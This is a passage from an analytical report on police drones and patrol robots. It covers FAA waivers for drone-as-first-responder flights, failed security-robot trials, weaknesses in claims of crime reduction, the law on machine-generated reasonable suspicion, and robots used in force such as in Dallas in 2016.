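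If Pueblo had sent a drone to every alert, there would have been between four and five flights a day. If its police had found evidence of a gun crime as rarely as Chicago's did, they would have found none on nearly 3,100 of the 3,383 flights. The alerts also led responders to 37 injured people, to whom they gave potentially life-saving first aid. But the drone connection was new, so responders must have reached most of those people without it. The case for automatic launch depends on how much sooner help would have reached them with a drone.

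### Permission to fly out of sight

American aviation rules require pilots to see and avoid other aircraft, so a police department needs a waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to fly a drone beyond its operator's sight. An FAA representative told the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that the FAA granted 976 waivers for drone-as-first-responder flights between 2018 and April 2025. The FAA then introduced a faster process, and more than 1,000 agencies had the new waivers by February 2026. The rate rose from about a dozen waivers a month to about a hundred.

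Under the old system, approval often took several months. CJTTEC reports that most applicants now get an answer within a week. By 30 November 2026, the FAA's online list of the new waivers had 1,600 entries, although some agencies appear more than once.

Far fewer agencies have a working DFR programme than have permission to fly. Fire and rescue services also hold waivers, and some police departments have obtained one without launching anything. CJTTEC put the number of agencies with a DFR programme at several dozen, and even Flock's 85 contracts would account for only a small share of the agencies with permission.

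The FAA's *Part 91 Public Aircraft/Public Safety Operations Certificate of Waiver and Authorization* (2025) lists the terms of the waiver. About 87 percent of applicants choose a version that generally keeps the drone within 200 feet of the ground or close to buildings and other obstacles, where few aircraft fly. The rest can fly drones up to 400 feet but need equipment that detects other aircraft. A waiver lasts four years, covers flights by day and night, and requires no regular reports to the FAA.

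These terms cover collisions and falling drones. They don't determine whether a flight was worth making or what the camera may record. The FAA calls DFR "a concept, not a special set of flight regulations", and each department has to decide which calls justify sending a drone. But the FAA warns departments that plan to send one to every call. Most calls aren't life-or-death emergencies, and a drone that fails in the air can injure someone below, so the FAA advises these departments to consider a parachute or a model that meets its standards for flying over people. A flight after a false alert carries the same risk.

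The FAA may soon issue general rules for routine flights beyond the operator's sight. Its deadline is 7 December 2026, but the final version was still under federal review on 3 December, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026).

### One pilot, several drones

As recently as 2023, a DFR flight usually needed a remote pilot, an observer to watch the sky, and often someone on the roof to launch the drone or change its battery. Some departments were allowed to fly without an observer, but only at low altitude in emergencies. In 2024 the FAA began to approve routine police flights without observers. Skydio, which makes the drones that New York police fly, said in *FAA Issues Revolutionary Approval to NYPD* that a single remote pilot there could now handle a mission from the preflight check to landing with nobody beside the drone.

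In September 2025, Las Vegas police became the first department with permission for one pilot to fly up to four Skydio drones at once. The conditions in Skydio's *Certificate of Waiver* include a maximum range of three miles and a parachute for flights over people. By March 2026, twelve more police agencies, including those of New York and San Francisco, had similar permission, according to Player and Stoltz's article on Skydio's website, *The BVLOS Revolution Continues*.

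The standard waiver allows each pilot one drone, and a police department needs separate approval for more. Zoldi reports in *FAA Sharpens Drone Rules for First Responders* that FAA officials, speaking at a conference in early 2026, said they review these requests case by case and typically set the limit at about four. Player and Stoltz describe the process as streamlined. Both accounts could be right if the FAA has simplified the application but still examines each one individually.

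The FAA has allowed one pilot to supervise many more drones when the work is more predictable. In July 2026, its *Certificate of Waiver and Authorization* (2026) allowed Skydio to have one pilot supervise up to 20 drones, provided the drones follow preplanned routes inside controlled sites and do not hover over bystanders. Police could not use this permission for emergency calls, because a DFR drone goes wherever the call comes from and often hovers over the people there.

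A pilot with permission to fly four drones will rarely be handling four emergencies at once. Las Vegas police made over 10,000 drone flights in 2025, the most of any American police force, according to DroneXL (2026). That is about 27 a day. If each flight lasted half an hour, the drones would spend less than 14 hours a day in the air combined, so on average less than one would be flying at any time. The extra drones help mainly when calls overlap or when a drone with a low battery needs replacing.

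When one pilot has several drones in the air, she is "on the loop" for most of the flying, meaning that she supervises the software and can step in. Skydio's software steers each drone around obstacles, and the pilot can pause or land all of them with one command. This makes a collision less likely, but it doesn't help her notice, on one of several screens, that the object in a man's hand is a phone. A busy pilot may also start approving launches without much thought, for example if a gunshot alert arrives while she is following a car chase on another screen.

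### Faster help or routine filming?

The first argument police make for DFR is speed. In Brookhaven, drones reached the scene first on 72 percent of more than 1,700 calls in 2024, with an average response time of 70 seconds. A former officer who started the programme in Pearland, Texas, told the FAA that its drones arrived three to six minutes before officers. DroneXL reports an average of 97 seconds in Chula Vista, but only for calls where the drone arrived first, which leaves out some slower trips. It is still plausible that a drone flying in a straight line will arrive before a patrol car in traffic.

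A drone's speed matters most where officers are slow to arrive. In New Orleans, the average police response time rose from 51 minutes in 2019 to 146 minutes in 2023, according to CJTTEC. A drone could show within minutes whether a caller was in danger, but it couldn't take a statement or arrest anyone, so a caller who needed an officer might still wait over two hours.

The evidence on officer safety comes mostly from individual cases. In August 2024, three armed men forced their way into a house in Queens, New York, and held several residents. A senior New York police official told the FAA that police drones with infrared cameras showed officers exactly where the intruders were, and that officers arrested them. CJTTEC says a drone might also show that a reported gun is really a phone or a lighter. Both benefits are plausible, but to measure them, departments would need to compare injuries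 and use of force on similar calls with and without a drone.

Making officers safer can put other people at risk. John Meehan of the FAA said at the 2026 conference that police and fire agencies regularly "transfer the risk" from officers to bystanders while asking for waivers in the name of safety. That may be justified during an armed robbery but is harder to justify for a noise complaint.

As part of the civil-liberties case against DFR, EFF cites an analysis of Chula Vista's flights by the magazine *Government Technology*, which found that drones often went to low-risk calls about loud music, homeless people or someone's mental health. The analysis draws on the department's own flight data, so it is good evidence that police use DFR for much more than violent emergencies. It doesn't show that all those flights were pointless. An officer going to see a distressed man may approach more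 calmly after watching him from above, although the drone may make the man more frightened.

EFF's broader objection is that drones film places a patrol officer can't normally see, such as back gardens, roofs and rooms with uncovered windows. It points to leaked footage from San Francisco, where police drones watched innocent people for minutes without being noticed. The footage doesn't show how often this happens. EFF also notes that police can use the video for other purposes, since Flock's drones can now read number plates. A flight to a noise complaint could also record which cars were parked along the way.

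Police departments in Brookhaven, Chula Vista and Montgomery County, Maryland, ban weapons on drones, random surveillance and deliberately filming people where they can reasonably expect privacy. But a drone flying to a call can still film dozens of gardens along the way without anyone intending it. A department could reduce such filming by keeping the camera pointed at the horizon until the drone arrives.

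Chula Vista also publishes a map of every mission, more than 25,000 so far. Residents can see where the drones went but not what they recorded, and the city faced a lawsuit in 2021 after it refused to give a journalist the footage. A department that allowed automatic launches could add to its public log what triggered each flight and whether officers found anything when they arrived. Residents could then count the flights that began with an alert nobody could confirm.

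## Have police robots worked where they were tried?

Police drones have spread quickly in the United States, but ground robots have a much poorer record. Proof News, a nonprofit outlet that investigates AI, searched news articles and contacted contract holders for a report it published with 404 Media in August 2026. It found at least 21 deployments of security robots since 2015, at least 13 of which had ended. The company Knightscope had the most contracts and most of the cancellations.

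Thirteen of the 21 programmes are known to have ended, but this isn't a failure rate for the industry because both numbers are minimums. Some clients did not reply, so a few of the other eight programmes may be over too. The 21 probably leave out many deployments, since Daxbot alone had 30 to 40 security machines in four states, according to Salem Reporter's *City tests security robots in Salem parking garage*. News articles tend to cover city pilots and accidents, such as robots falling into fountains, and may never mention a robot that has patrolled a warehouse for five years without incident.

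A programme can also end for reasons that have little to do with how well the robot worked. Hayward, California, dropped the K5 in its parking garage in 2020 because of the pandemic's effect on its budget, according to Slashdot's *Do Security Robots Reduce Crime?*, which summarises an NBC News report. A San Francisco animal shelter had reported less crime but gave up its robot after a public outcry, according to *San Francisco Security Robot Fired After Public Outcry* (Morris, 2017). Huntington Park has kept its K5 for years.

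### Five trials that ended

New York wanted its K5 robot to deter crime in the Times Square subway station and send police live video. In April 2023 officials announced a seven-month pilot in which the robot would "at first be joined by a human partner" (Fortune, 2023). It patrolled for two months, from early October to early December, and two officers had to stay with it the whole time. Mayor Eric Adams suggested they were there to prevent vandalism and promised they would leave once the pilot was over. Instead the robot was moved to a storage room in the station, where passengers could see it through a window, while the city was still paying for a six-month contract. Sommerfeldt reports in *NYPD 'robocop' no longer patrolling following end of pilot program* that the mayor's spokesman did not explain why.

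Adams called the robot a good investment at $9 an hour, but that price didn't include the two officers. Their presence also made it impossible to learn whether the robot deterred anyone, because a thief who stayed away might have been avoiding the officers. Shane Ferro, a lawyer at the Legal Aid Society, objected that police had never explained what the K5 could do that the station's cameras couldn't.

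Dublin, Ohio, put its K5 robot in a parking garage on 25 July 2025. (404 Media places it in a downtown park, but the robot intended for the park never went on duty.) WOSU reports that in nearly ten months the robot identified no criminal incidents and helped with no arrests. The city sent it back and expected the final cost to be $67,548 after a partial refund. The robot may have found no crime because it scared offenders away, because it missed them, or because the garage had hardly any crime to begin with. Dublin could have checked the last possibility beforehand by counting police reports from the garage.

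San Antonio's airport gave its robot a narrower job. Staff open secure doors by mistake every day, and federal rules require someone to respond to each alarm. The K5 was meant to go to the door so that an official in the command centre could check the person's badge through its camera. The airport's director told the city council that this differed from New York's trial because the robot would work in secured areas, away from the public. According to San Antonio Report, the council debated for 45 minutes, then voted 7–3 for a one-year contract that the airport could end after 30 days. The airport later ended the contract because of the problems with alarms, badges and navigation described earlier.

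This is the clearest failure of the five. The airport knew what it wanted the robot to do, so a month was enough to find out that the robot couldn't do it. The setting was also relatively easy, indoors and without crowds.

Salem, Oregon, hired three robots from Daxbot to discourage reckless driving, trespassing and partying in a downtown car park. Two patrolled from 4 p.m. to 7 a.m. while the third stood by. Whenever a robot detected a person, Daxbot staff in another town watched the live video and decided whether to call the city's security contractor or the police. Early in the trial, a Daxbot salesperson told Salem Reporter that the staff had not yet called either. The trial began on 2 February 2026 and ended in April, when a city spokesperson said there was no more money for robot security.

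In January 2025, a security company brought three Daxbots to a business campus in Tempe, Arizona, to warn off trespassers. Adam Pioth, who posted the "leave the premises" video, came back dozens of times to see them. Phoenix New Times (2025) describes an evening when the robots told three young men to leave, and Pioth talked the men out of kicking them. Shortly afterwards, two police officers questioned Pioth because someone had accused him of trespassing and damaging the robots. He denied the damage. The robots had attracted at least one person they were supposed to keep out, and had created work for the police. They were gone by March 2026, and neither the campus nor Daxbot explained why.

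### Harmful acts and missed emergencies

A robot can fail by causing harm or by doing nothing when someone needs it. In the best-known case of harm, a K5 ran over a 16-month-old boy's foot and bruised his leg at a shopping centre in Palo Alto, California, in 2016. Knightscope called it a "freakish accident" and said that the robot had veered to avoid the boy, who ran backwards into it. If that is right, the robot had detected him before the collision. A year later another K5 fell into a fountain in Washington, D.C., but hurt nobody.

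These are few accidents for a decade of use, but we can't calculate an accident rate without knowing how far the robots travelled. Most of the robots also move at walking pace, whereas a driverless patrol car could kill a child if it made the same mistake.

The best-known case of a police robot failing to help involved a K5 in Huntington Park. Cogo Guebara pressed its emergency button several times to report a fight, but the button was not yet connected to the police. The robot continued along its route, occasionally reminding people to keep the park clean, according to Gizmodo's *Useless Police Robot Fails to Call For Help When Needed*, which retells NBC News's original report. Futurism reports that help came only after bystanders phoned 911.

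This was not a mistake in the robot's software. A robot with no button might have been safer, because Guebara would probably have reached for a phone first. At San Antonio's airport, the alarm worked and staff knew about it, so the robot's poor response wasted their time but did not make them think help was coming.

Missed emergencies are harder to count than accidents. A collision leaves an injured person and often a news story, but if a robot passes a break-in when nobody else is there, people may never find out that it missed one. A police department can find some of these misses by comparing the crimes victims report with the robot's alerts from the same place and time. Without that comparison, the department can't easily tell a robot that misses nearly everything from one that guards a quiet building.

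### What the claims of success lack

The largest claim is from SUPCON, which says that monthly cases of helmetless riding and stop-line violations in Hangzhou fell by more than 40 percent. AsiaOne's version of the Reuters story gives no starting figure and does not identify who counted the cases or where.

The number of cases can fall even if the same share of riders break the rule. Suppose 5 percent of riders have no helmet. If 20,000 riders pass a junction in a holiday month and 12,000 pass in a quieter month, cases will fall from 1,000 to 600, or by 40 percent. The robots started work on 1 May, at the beginning of a public holiday, so if SUPCON used May as its starting point, some of the fall in cases may be due to tourists going home.

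If the robots did the counting, better software could produce the same result. In the earlier example, where 5 percent of riders have no helmet, the robot flags 95 of every 1,000 riders. If an update cut the false-alarm rate from 5 percent to 1 percent, the robot would flag 57, which is also a fall of 40 percent, even though the same number of people would be riding without helmets.

Comparing junctions that have robots with similar ones that don't would help to rule out other causes, such as hot weather or a citywide helmet campaign, which would affect both. The junctions would have to be similar because the robots' work varies by location. Those near West Lake and the zoo mainly guide pedestrians, while those at major junctions concentrate on offences by riders, according to eHangzhou's *Robot traffic police deployed in Hangzhou* (2026). Researchers would also need to avoid Binsheng Road,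 where another robot had been warning helmetless riders since 1 December 2025, according to eHangzhou's *Hangzhou debuts first AI traffic officer* (2025).

Police officers may account for part of the effect. When People's Daily visited a junction at rush hour, Chen Sanchuan was directing traffic on one side while the robot worked on the other. If a new robot usually comes with an officer, riders may be putting on helmets because the officer is there. The effect may also fade. Reuters published the claim in August, less than four months after the robots arrived, and riders may start to ignore the robots once they get used to them.

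The claim is still plausible, and less surprising than a claim that a robot cut car theft by 40 percent would be. Riders can roll back behind a line in a second, and a reminder at the right moment could well change what they do at that junction.

Salem's evidence is weaker. A police sergeant told Proof News that complaints about the car park were "drastically down" since the pilot ended, but he couldn't tell whether this was a lingering effect of the robots' patrols or the result of traffic-calming devices. The devices are a strong candidate, because the City of Salem had already credited speed bumps and other physical changes with reducing some of the trouble in *Security Robot to Launch at Pringle Parkade* (2026). Complaints from Salem's other car parks over the same months would have made a useful comparison.

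In Huntington Park, crime reports fell by 46 percent and arrests rose after the K5 robot arrived in 2019, according to a sponsored article in National Geographic. A percentage for one park is hard to interpret without the number of reports, because a 46 percent drop could mean a change from 13 reports to 7, which could easily happen by chance. If the comparison ran into 2020, the pandemic would also have changed how people used the park.

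Knightscope also advertises that one client had one or two vehicle break-ins or thefts a week before its robot arrived and none in the ten months after. At the old rate there would have been about 65, so the drop is too large to be luck. But it could have had another cause, such as police catching a thief who was responsible for many of the crimes, or the client installing better lights at the same time. The company also chose which clients to write about. Another client, the owner of a 1,000-unit apartment complex in Las Vegas, told NBC News that it had seen no dramatic change since its robot arrived, though it still thought the robot was a great tool.

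### What research on patrols and cameras suggests

No published controlled study appears to have tested whether patrol robots reduce crime. The closest evidence comes from trials of people on patrol. *'Lowering the threshold of effective deterrence'* (Ariel, Bland and Sutherland, 2017) reports a trial of unarmed security guards at railway stations in south-west England. The researchers randomly assigned extra patrols for six months to half of the stations that had averaged at least one crime a month. Tracking devices showed that guards made 41 percent more visits to those stations than to the others and spent 29 percent more time there. Victims reported 16 percent fewer crimes there.

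Over the same period, police detections at the places the guards patrolled were 49 percent higher. A patrol can prevent crime and uncover more of it at the same time, so if a city counts a robot's alerts, a successful robot may appear to have increased crime. Counting only victims' reports, however, will miss offences such as trespassing that have no obvious victim.

An older trial in Minneapolis found a similar effect for police officers. Researchers picked 55 of 110 crime hot spots at random and roughly doubled the police presence there for a year. Calls about crime fell by 6 to 13 percent, according to *General deterrent effects of police patrol in crime "hot spots"*. How often a patrol comes by may matter more than how long it stays. *"Soft" policing at hot spots* (2016), a trial of British community support officers, found signs of this, though only by comparing places that all got extra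 patrols. A robot that circles a site all night passes each spot often, which should help, but a thief can learn its route.

Cameras have a weaker record. Ariel and colleagues note that CCTV has not proved a strong deterrent in general but can work in the right conditions, such as a closely watched car park. It helps if someone acts on what the camera shows. In a randomised trial in Newark, New Jersey, violent crime and disorder fell when researchers tackled two common weaknesses of camera systems: too many cameras for each operator and slow dispatch of police. By contrast, when a man attacked Hayward's robot and knocked it over in 2019, police arrested nobody, despite clear video of the attack. Anyone who heard about that would have had less reason to fear the robot.

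People also take robots less seriously than they take guards. In *Stop Ignoring Me! On Fighting the Trivialization of Social Robots*, Schneider, Kanda and colleagues had a robot ask 160 people in a shopping mall to stop using their phones while walking, and about half ignored it. In *Autonomous Social Distancing in Urban Environments using a Quadruped Robot* (2020), a four-legged robot asked people in a park and on a university campus to keep their distance from each other, and about half ignored it too. There was no Covid in the city at the time, so people had little reason to obey.

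Better design can make people more likely to obey a robot. After Schneider and colleagues changed their robot's approach to anticipate people's excuses for ignoring it, significantly fewer of the next 167 people ignored it. In *Stop Doing it! Approaching Strategy for a Robot to Admonish Pedestrians* (2019), more people complied when the robot came up to them as a guard would, slightly faster and cutting the last corner. In *Field Trial of a Queue-Managing Security Guard Robot* (2024), Edirisinghe, Satake and colleagues report that a robot in a guard's uniform managed queues at a children's event in Japan for ten days, and that visitors generally did as it asked. But parents in a queue have far less to gain from defying a robot than a car thief does. Edirisinghe and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people who knew a robot was watching them kept misbehaving, thinking it slow and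 unintelligent and expecting to get away with it.

A patrol robot will probably deter less crime than a human guard. It might reduce reported crime by perhaps 5 to 15 percent if officers respond quickly to its alerts, but the effect could be close to zero if nobody responds.

### A trial that could settle the question

A 10 percent fall in incidents is too small to detect at one site. A car park that averages 50 incidents in ten months will often have as few as 43 or as many as 57 by chance, so a fall to 45 would look like ordinary variation. None of the five American trials could have detected an effect of that size.

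A useful trial would need many sites and assign robots to half of them at random, as Ariel and colleagues did with guards. The table shows roughly how many car parks a one-year trial would need for an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect, using the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance. The estimates are based on five incidents a month in each car park without a robot.

| True fall in incidents | Incidents needed at sites without robots | Car parks needed in total |
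|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 1,490 | 50 |
| 16% | about 570 | 20 |
| 40% | about 80 | 4 |

These numbers are optimistic because they hold only if incidents are independent, and one gang can break into ten cars in a night. With only four car parks, one unusual site could distort the comparison. But if robots cut crime by 40 percent, as some of the claims imply, a fairly cheap trial would probably show it. For years Knightscope has had clients with several properties, so the cost of a trial doesn't explain the lack of one.

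The researchers should use victims' reports and calls to the police as their main measure, and publish that choice before the trial starts. They should count every site that was due to get a robot, including any where the robot broke down or never arrived, because buyers face those failures too. They should also check nearby streets in case thieves moved there. A third group of car parks, each with a bright, obvious camera on a pole, would show whether the robot's movement adds anything. The researchers should log the hours that officers spend guarding or rescuing robots, which in New York came to two officer-hours for every hour of patrol.

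China already has a good opportunity to test traffic robots, because SUPCON expected in August to roughly quadruple its fleet, to almost 200 robots, by the end of 2026. Cities that receive robots in batches could draw lots to decide which junctions get them first, then compare those junctions with the ones still waiting. People who don't work for SUPCON could count helmets on footage from fixed cameras, both at the junction and a few hundred metres further on, because riders who put on a helmet for the robot may take it off again.

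## Can a robot's own judgement justify a stop or the use of force?

In American law, a machine's output can justify a stop by itself if the machine reliably measured the offence, as a radar gun does. If software has only classed someone as suspicious, an officer will usually need more evidence. The case for letting a robot decide to use force is much weaker. In the one American police killing by robot, officers made the decision and controlled the machine.

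### What an officer needs for a stop

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches and seizures. In *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), the Supreme Court let police stop a person briefly on less evidence than an arrest requires. The officer needs "reasonable suspicion", which must rest on more than a hunch. It requires specific facts, and sensible inferences from them, that suggest this particular person is involved in crime. Judges weigh all the facts together and have refused to define reasonable suspicion as a percentage, but when C.M.A. McCauliff surveyed federal judges for a 1982 article, they put it at about 31 percent on average.

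Ferguson (2015), in *Big Data and Predictive Reasonable Suspicion*, describes reasonable suspicion as a "small data" doctrine, suited to an officer who knows only a few facts about a stranger in one place. A patrol robot that checks number plates and faces against databases could give the officer far more information. Suppose two men stroll past a row of parked cars in the same way, and the robot matches one of them to an old theft conviction. His stroll now looks like the start of a crime. Ferguson warns that enough data lets officers justify stops under a rule meant to protect people from them.

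Rich (2016) argues in *Machine Learning, Automated Suspicion Algorithms, and the Fourth Amendment* that existing legal doctrine can't cope with a machine inferring who is probably offending, which only people used to do. An automated suspicion algorithm learns from past data to make this inference, whereas a plate reader supplies a fact and leaves the officer to decide what to infer from it.

Courts have fairly readily accepted simpler kinds of machine help. In *Kansas v. Glover* (2020), a deputy ran a pickup truck's plate, learned that the owner's licence had been revoked, and stopped the truck without checking who was driving. The Supreme Court upheld the stop because the owner of a vehicle is often its driver. The American Constitution Society's *The Originalist Road Not Taken in Kansas v. Glover* treats the case as being as much about police databases as about suspicion, and notes that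 the deputy typed in the plate by hand. A driverless patrol car with a plate reader could check every vehicle it passed.

The Court added that other facts can cancel the suspicion, for example if the owner is a man in his sixties and the driver is a woman in her twenties. An officer on the road might notice the difference, but an officer who receives the match from a robot two miles away will notice it only if the camera caught the driver's face and the officer looks at the picture.

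### One alert at half past two in the morning

Suppose a driverless patrol car passes through a car park at 2.30 a.m. and sends an officer an alert. The alert reads "possible vehicle break-in, man in grey hoodie, row C" and includes a score of 0.87 and a ten-second clip. The officer is four minutes away.

Suppose also that the software flags 90 percent of people who are breaking into cars and 1 percent of everyone else. Over a few months, 2,000 people walk through the car park at night, and four of them are thieves. The software will flag about 24 people, by the same arithmetic as for the Hangzhou helmets. Fewer than four of them will be thieves, so about 15 percent of its alerts will be right. The 87 percent score doesn't change this, because it measures how well the scene fits a category. It can be read as an 87 percent chance of crime only if someone has checked such scores against what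 really happened.

If the officer stops the man because of the alert alone, she will struggle to defend the stop, because she can say only that a program picked him out and can't describe anything he did. A judge would want to know how often these alerts prove right in car parks at night, who tested them, and whether the man she stopped was the man in the clip, since many people wear grey hoodies.

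Drug-sniffing dogs offer a rough precedent. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the Supreme Court said that a dog's alert can justify searching a vehicle if the dog has proved reliable in controlled tests, but that the defence may challenge its training and record. Such a search needs probable cause, while a stop needs only reasonable suspicion, which is a lower standard. A court might well accept a robot's alert as grounds for a stop if the robot had been thoroughly tested, but a vendor's claim of 95 percent accuracy would be weak evidence of reliability.

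Courts have already considered whether an alert from a gunshot detector can justify a stop. In *United States v. Rickmon* (2020), a federal appeals court upheld the stop of a car that was driving away from the site of a ShotSpotter alert in Peoria, Illinois. But the police also had emergency calls, and there was no other car on the street. The judges questioned whether a single alert would have been enough.

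Now suppose the officer watches the clip first, and it shows the man pulling at three door handles. If thieves do this in 60 percent of break-ins, and the innocent people the software flags do it 2 percent of the time, the chance that he is a thief rises from 15 to about 84 percent. The officer can also describe what she saw to a judge. If the clip instead shows a car's lights flash as he presses a key, the suspicion disappears.

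The clip gives the officer new evidence only if something other than touching door handles set off the alert. If the software flags anyone who touches several cars, the clip will nearly always show someone doing that. It would confirm only that the software had followed its rule, and an officer who treated it as further grounds for suspicion would be counting the same evidence twice.

Simmons (2016) is more hopeful. In *Quantifying Criminal Procedure*, he argues that algorithms could judge suspicion far more accurately than police do now, so that fewer innocent people are stopped and searched. The comparison with human officers is fair, but the officers' record is poor. New York police made 4.4 million stops between January 2004 and June 2012, and 88 percent led to no arrest or summons. By that measure, even the 15 percent alert is no worse than the officers were. But a federal judge ruled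 in 2013 that the city had been stopping people unconstitutionally, so matching its record would not justify a robot's stops. Robots would also reduce the number of innocent people stopped only if officers made fewer stops themselves.

Simmons also sees obstacles, including the risk that an algorithm or its data relies on race. If past officers searched some neighbourhoods more heavily, they will have found more crime in those neighbourhoods, and software trained on the officers' records will rate residents there as more suspicious.

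Courts often defer to the trained judgement of police officers, who may recognise a drug deal where a layman sees a handshake. Joh (2019), in *The Consequences of Automating and Deskilling the Police*, argues that automation undermines this deference, because an officer who repeats what the software told her is not using the skill that justified it.

### Following someone without suspicion

A weak alert can still lead to a stop indirectly, because American police need no grounds to watch a person in public. In *The New Surveillance Discretion*, Joh (2016) calls the freedom to choose whom to watch "surveillance discretion" and says the Fourth Amendment barely regulates it. Judges have seldom worried about this because police could follow only a few people. Machines that sort through whole crowds remove that limit.

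In the car park, the robot can lawfully follow the man in the hoodie because of an alert that couldn't justify stopping him. If it follows him for long enough, it may record something that does justify a stop. He may also run, and the Supreme Court held in *Illinois v. Wardlow* (2000) that unprovoked flight from police in a high-crime area can create reasonable suspicion. Applying this to robots without much thought would be a mistake, because plenty of innocent people would hurry away from a 420-pound machine that had begun to follow them at night.

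A robot might stop someone, in the legal sense, without touching him. American courts treat a person as seized if he submits to a show of police authority. If a police robot says "stay where you are" and a man stays, it has arguably seized him, although no officer decided there were grounds to stop him.

Isaacs and colleagues say that police robots don't carry out stops at present, and that we may decide they never should, or should do so only under an officer's supervision. They distinguish rules that constrain police from rules that give police extra power. The constraints should generally apply to robots, since being detained for an hour without grounds is as bad for the person whether an officer or a robot does it. But the reason for an extra power may not apply when a robot carries out the stop. Police may pat down a suspect for weapons during a stop because he might hurt the officer,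 which he can't do if the officer is somewhere else. The Policing Project's *Search*, a set of model rules, would therefore bar police from using robots to frisk people, except to prevent an imminent risk of death or injury.

### What speed cameras do differently

Speed cameras have detected offences for decades without anyone ordering each photograph. A camera measures the speed of each passing car and photographs those above a set speed, and the authorities post a penalty to the owner. In many American programmes, a police officer or trained technician must approve each notice before it is sent.

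The arrangement is tolerable largely because speed is a physical quantity and the law sets the limit as a number. Engineers can test the device against a known speed, and there may be a second way to check each reading. One older type of British camera took two photographs, half a second apart, of the car crossing lines painted on the road. A car at 40 miles an hour covers about nine metres in that time, so anybody with the photographs could use the lines to check the radar reading. There is no equivalent check on a robot's judgement that someone was walking suspiciously.

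The timing of the penalty also matters. A driver who gets a wrong notice can dispute it from home before paying, but a man whom police wrongly stop at 2.30 a.m. loses half an hour, and may be searched, before anyone hears his side.

Human review does not reliably catch a machine's errors. In December 2012 the Baltimore Sun reported that a driver had received a $40 speeding ticket although the photographs and video showed his car standing still at a red light. The city's process included a review by a police officer. This is a very simple case of automation bias, since looking at the brake lights would have been enough to reveal the error.

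A machine's output can justify a stop when it is evidence of an offence. An officer whose radar gun shows a car at 60 in a 40 zone may pull it over on that reading. Hangzhou's helmet warnings are slightly weaker grounds, because the software classifies an image rather than measuring something, but a person can check the picture for a helmet. Alerts about trespassing or odd behaviour are the weakest grounds. A sensible police force would set different rules for each kind of output, and would never send an officer to detain someone on a trespassing or behaviour alert alone.

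### Dallas and San Francisco

On 7 July 2016 a gunman, Micah Johnson, fired on police at a protest in Dallas. He killed five officers and injured nine other people (Har and Lauer, 2022, *San Francisco police approved to deploy 'killer robots'*). After negotiations failed, police attached a pound of C4 explosive to a bomb-disposal robot, sent it towards him and detonated the charge. He was the first person American police killed with a robot.

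Joh stresses in *Police Robots Need to Be Regulated to Avoid Potential Risks* that the robot in Dallas was remote-controlled. Officers chose the target, the weapon and the moment, so the case is not a precedent for relying on a robot's own judgement. A grand jury declined to charge the officers in 2018.

According to FindLaw, the constitutional test is the same for a gun, a fist or a robot. It asks whether the suspect posed an imminent threat and whether the officer's decision was warranted. But the killing raised a question about distance, because an officer using a robot may be behind a wall, where the suspect can't reach her. In *Dallas Police's 'Bomb Robot' Raises Sticky Questions*, a HuffPost article carried by Stanford CIS, Joh asked what "objectively reasonable" lethal force would look like when the police are far from the danger. Police in Dallas could point to a man who had just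 killed five people and was still armed, but the same distance would be a reason to wait in a quieter siege.

San Francisco tried to set rules for the use of force by robots in advance, after a new California law required police to list their military-grade equipment and seek public approval for it. On 29 November 2022 the city's Board of Supervisors voted 8–3 to let police use robots armed with explosives when lives were at stake and there was no alternative. Only a few senior officers could authorise this. These robots, too, were remote-controlled. A week later, after a public backlash, the board voted unanimously to ban lethal robots for the time being and sent the issue back to a committee, according to The Robot Report. Oakland's police had dropped a similar proposal that October.

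Public reports up to mid-2026 do not appear to show any police force letting a robot use force against a person without a human order, though they can't rule out a secret programme or an unreported trial. In all the publicised cases, a person was at the controls. In June 2026, for example, deputies in Sacramento County, California, flew a drone into a cluttered house and used a magnet to take a knife from a man who had not answered negotiators. Schneier (2026), in *Robot Police Officers*, calls this a small step towards robot police. Several of his readers noticed that the man didn't move or tighten his grip, and doubted that the method would work on anyone who did.

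The Policing Project's *Force* says that American police have not used a robot for lethal force since Dallas. Isaacs and colleagues list robots abroad that carry pepper spray, tear gas or paintballs, but these robots don't necessarily decide when to use their weapons.

### Could a machine apply the rules on force?

International standards are stricter than the American constitutional test. The UN's *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials* (1990) require police to try non-violent means first, as far as possible. Any force must be necessary and proportionate to the seriousness of the offence and the lawful aim. Police may intentionally use lethal force only when it is strictly unavoidable in order to protect life. They should normally identify themselves, give a warning and allow time to obey it. The principles aren't a treaty, but human rights bodies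 rely on them when they interpret the right to life.

Suppose a man is standing in his own doorway with a kitchen knife. Detecting the knife is easier than deciding whether force is necessary. To decide that, someone has to judge whether he means to use the knife, whether he has understood the order to drop it, and whether ten more minutes of talking would work. He may not have understood the order because he is deaf or drunk, and he may be holding the knife because he was cooking.

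In *"Hands Up, Don't Shoot!"* (2016), Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, accepts that designers might get a robot to recognise raised hands as surrender, but he finds the other parts of the legal guidelines much harder to implement. He concludes that automating violent or lethal police force would be unethical. In *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic argue that autonomous weapons could not properly judge whether force is necessary or proportionate, and would lack the human qualities that help officers calm a situation. Human Rights Watch (2021) had already called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons in policing as well as war.

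Part of this argument depends on how capable machines are, and AI is improving quickly. In *Address Behaviour Vulnerabilities in the Next Generation of Autonomous Robots*, Colledanchise (2021) imagines a police drone that enters an abandoned building, sees a woman firing a rifle at a man, and fires its Taser at her. The two are playing airsoft, a game with toy guns. People also get these decisions badly wrong. Colledanchise notes that three police officers in Sweden shot dead a disabled man who was carrying a toy gun. If a machine made fewer such mistakes than officers do, this part of the argument would be weaker.

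It would be very hard to show that a machine had reached that standard. To be 95 percent confident that a robot wrongly used force in fewer than one in 1,000 armed confrontations, a police force would need to observe about 3,000 confrontations in a row without an error. No one could responsibly run that trial on the public. Simulations could provide enough confrontations, but a real person may be dangerous or harmless for reasons that the simulation's designers did not think of.

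Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued that a machine which decides to kill treats a person as an object, and so violates human dignity even when it picks the right target. One reply is that a frightened officer who shoots an innocent man doesn't respect his dignity either. I don't think this refutes Heyns's argument, since we can ask the officer for her reasons and blame her if they were bad. Still, people who care mainly about the number of deaths will find his argument less persuasive than evidence about mistakes.

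### Would a robot wait longer before using force?

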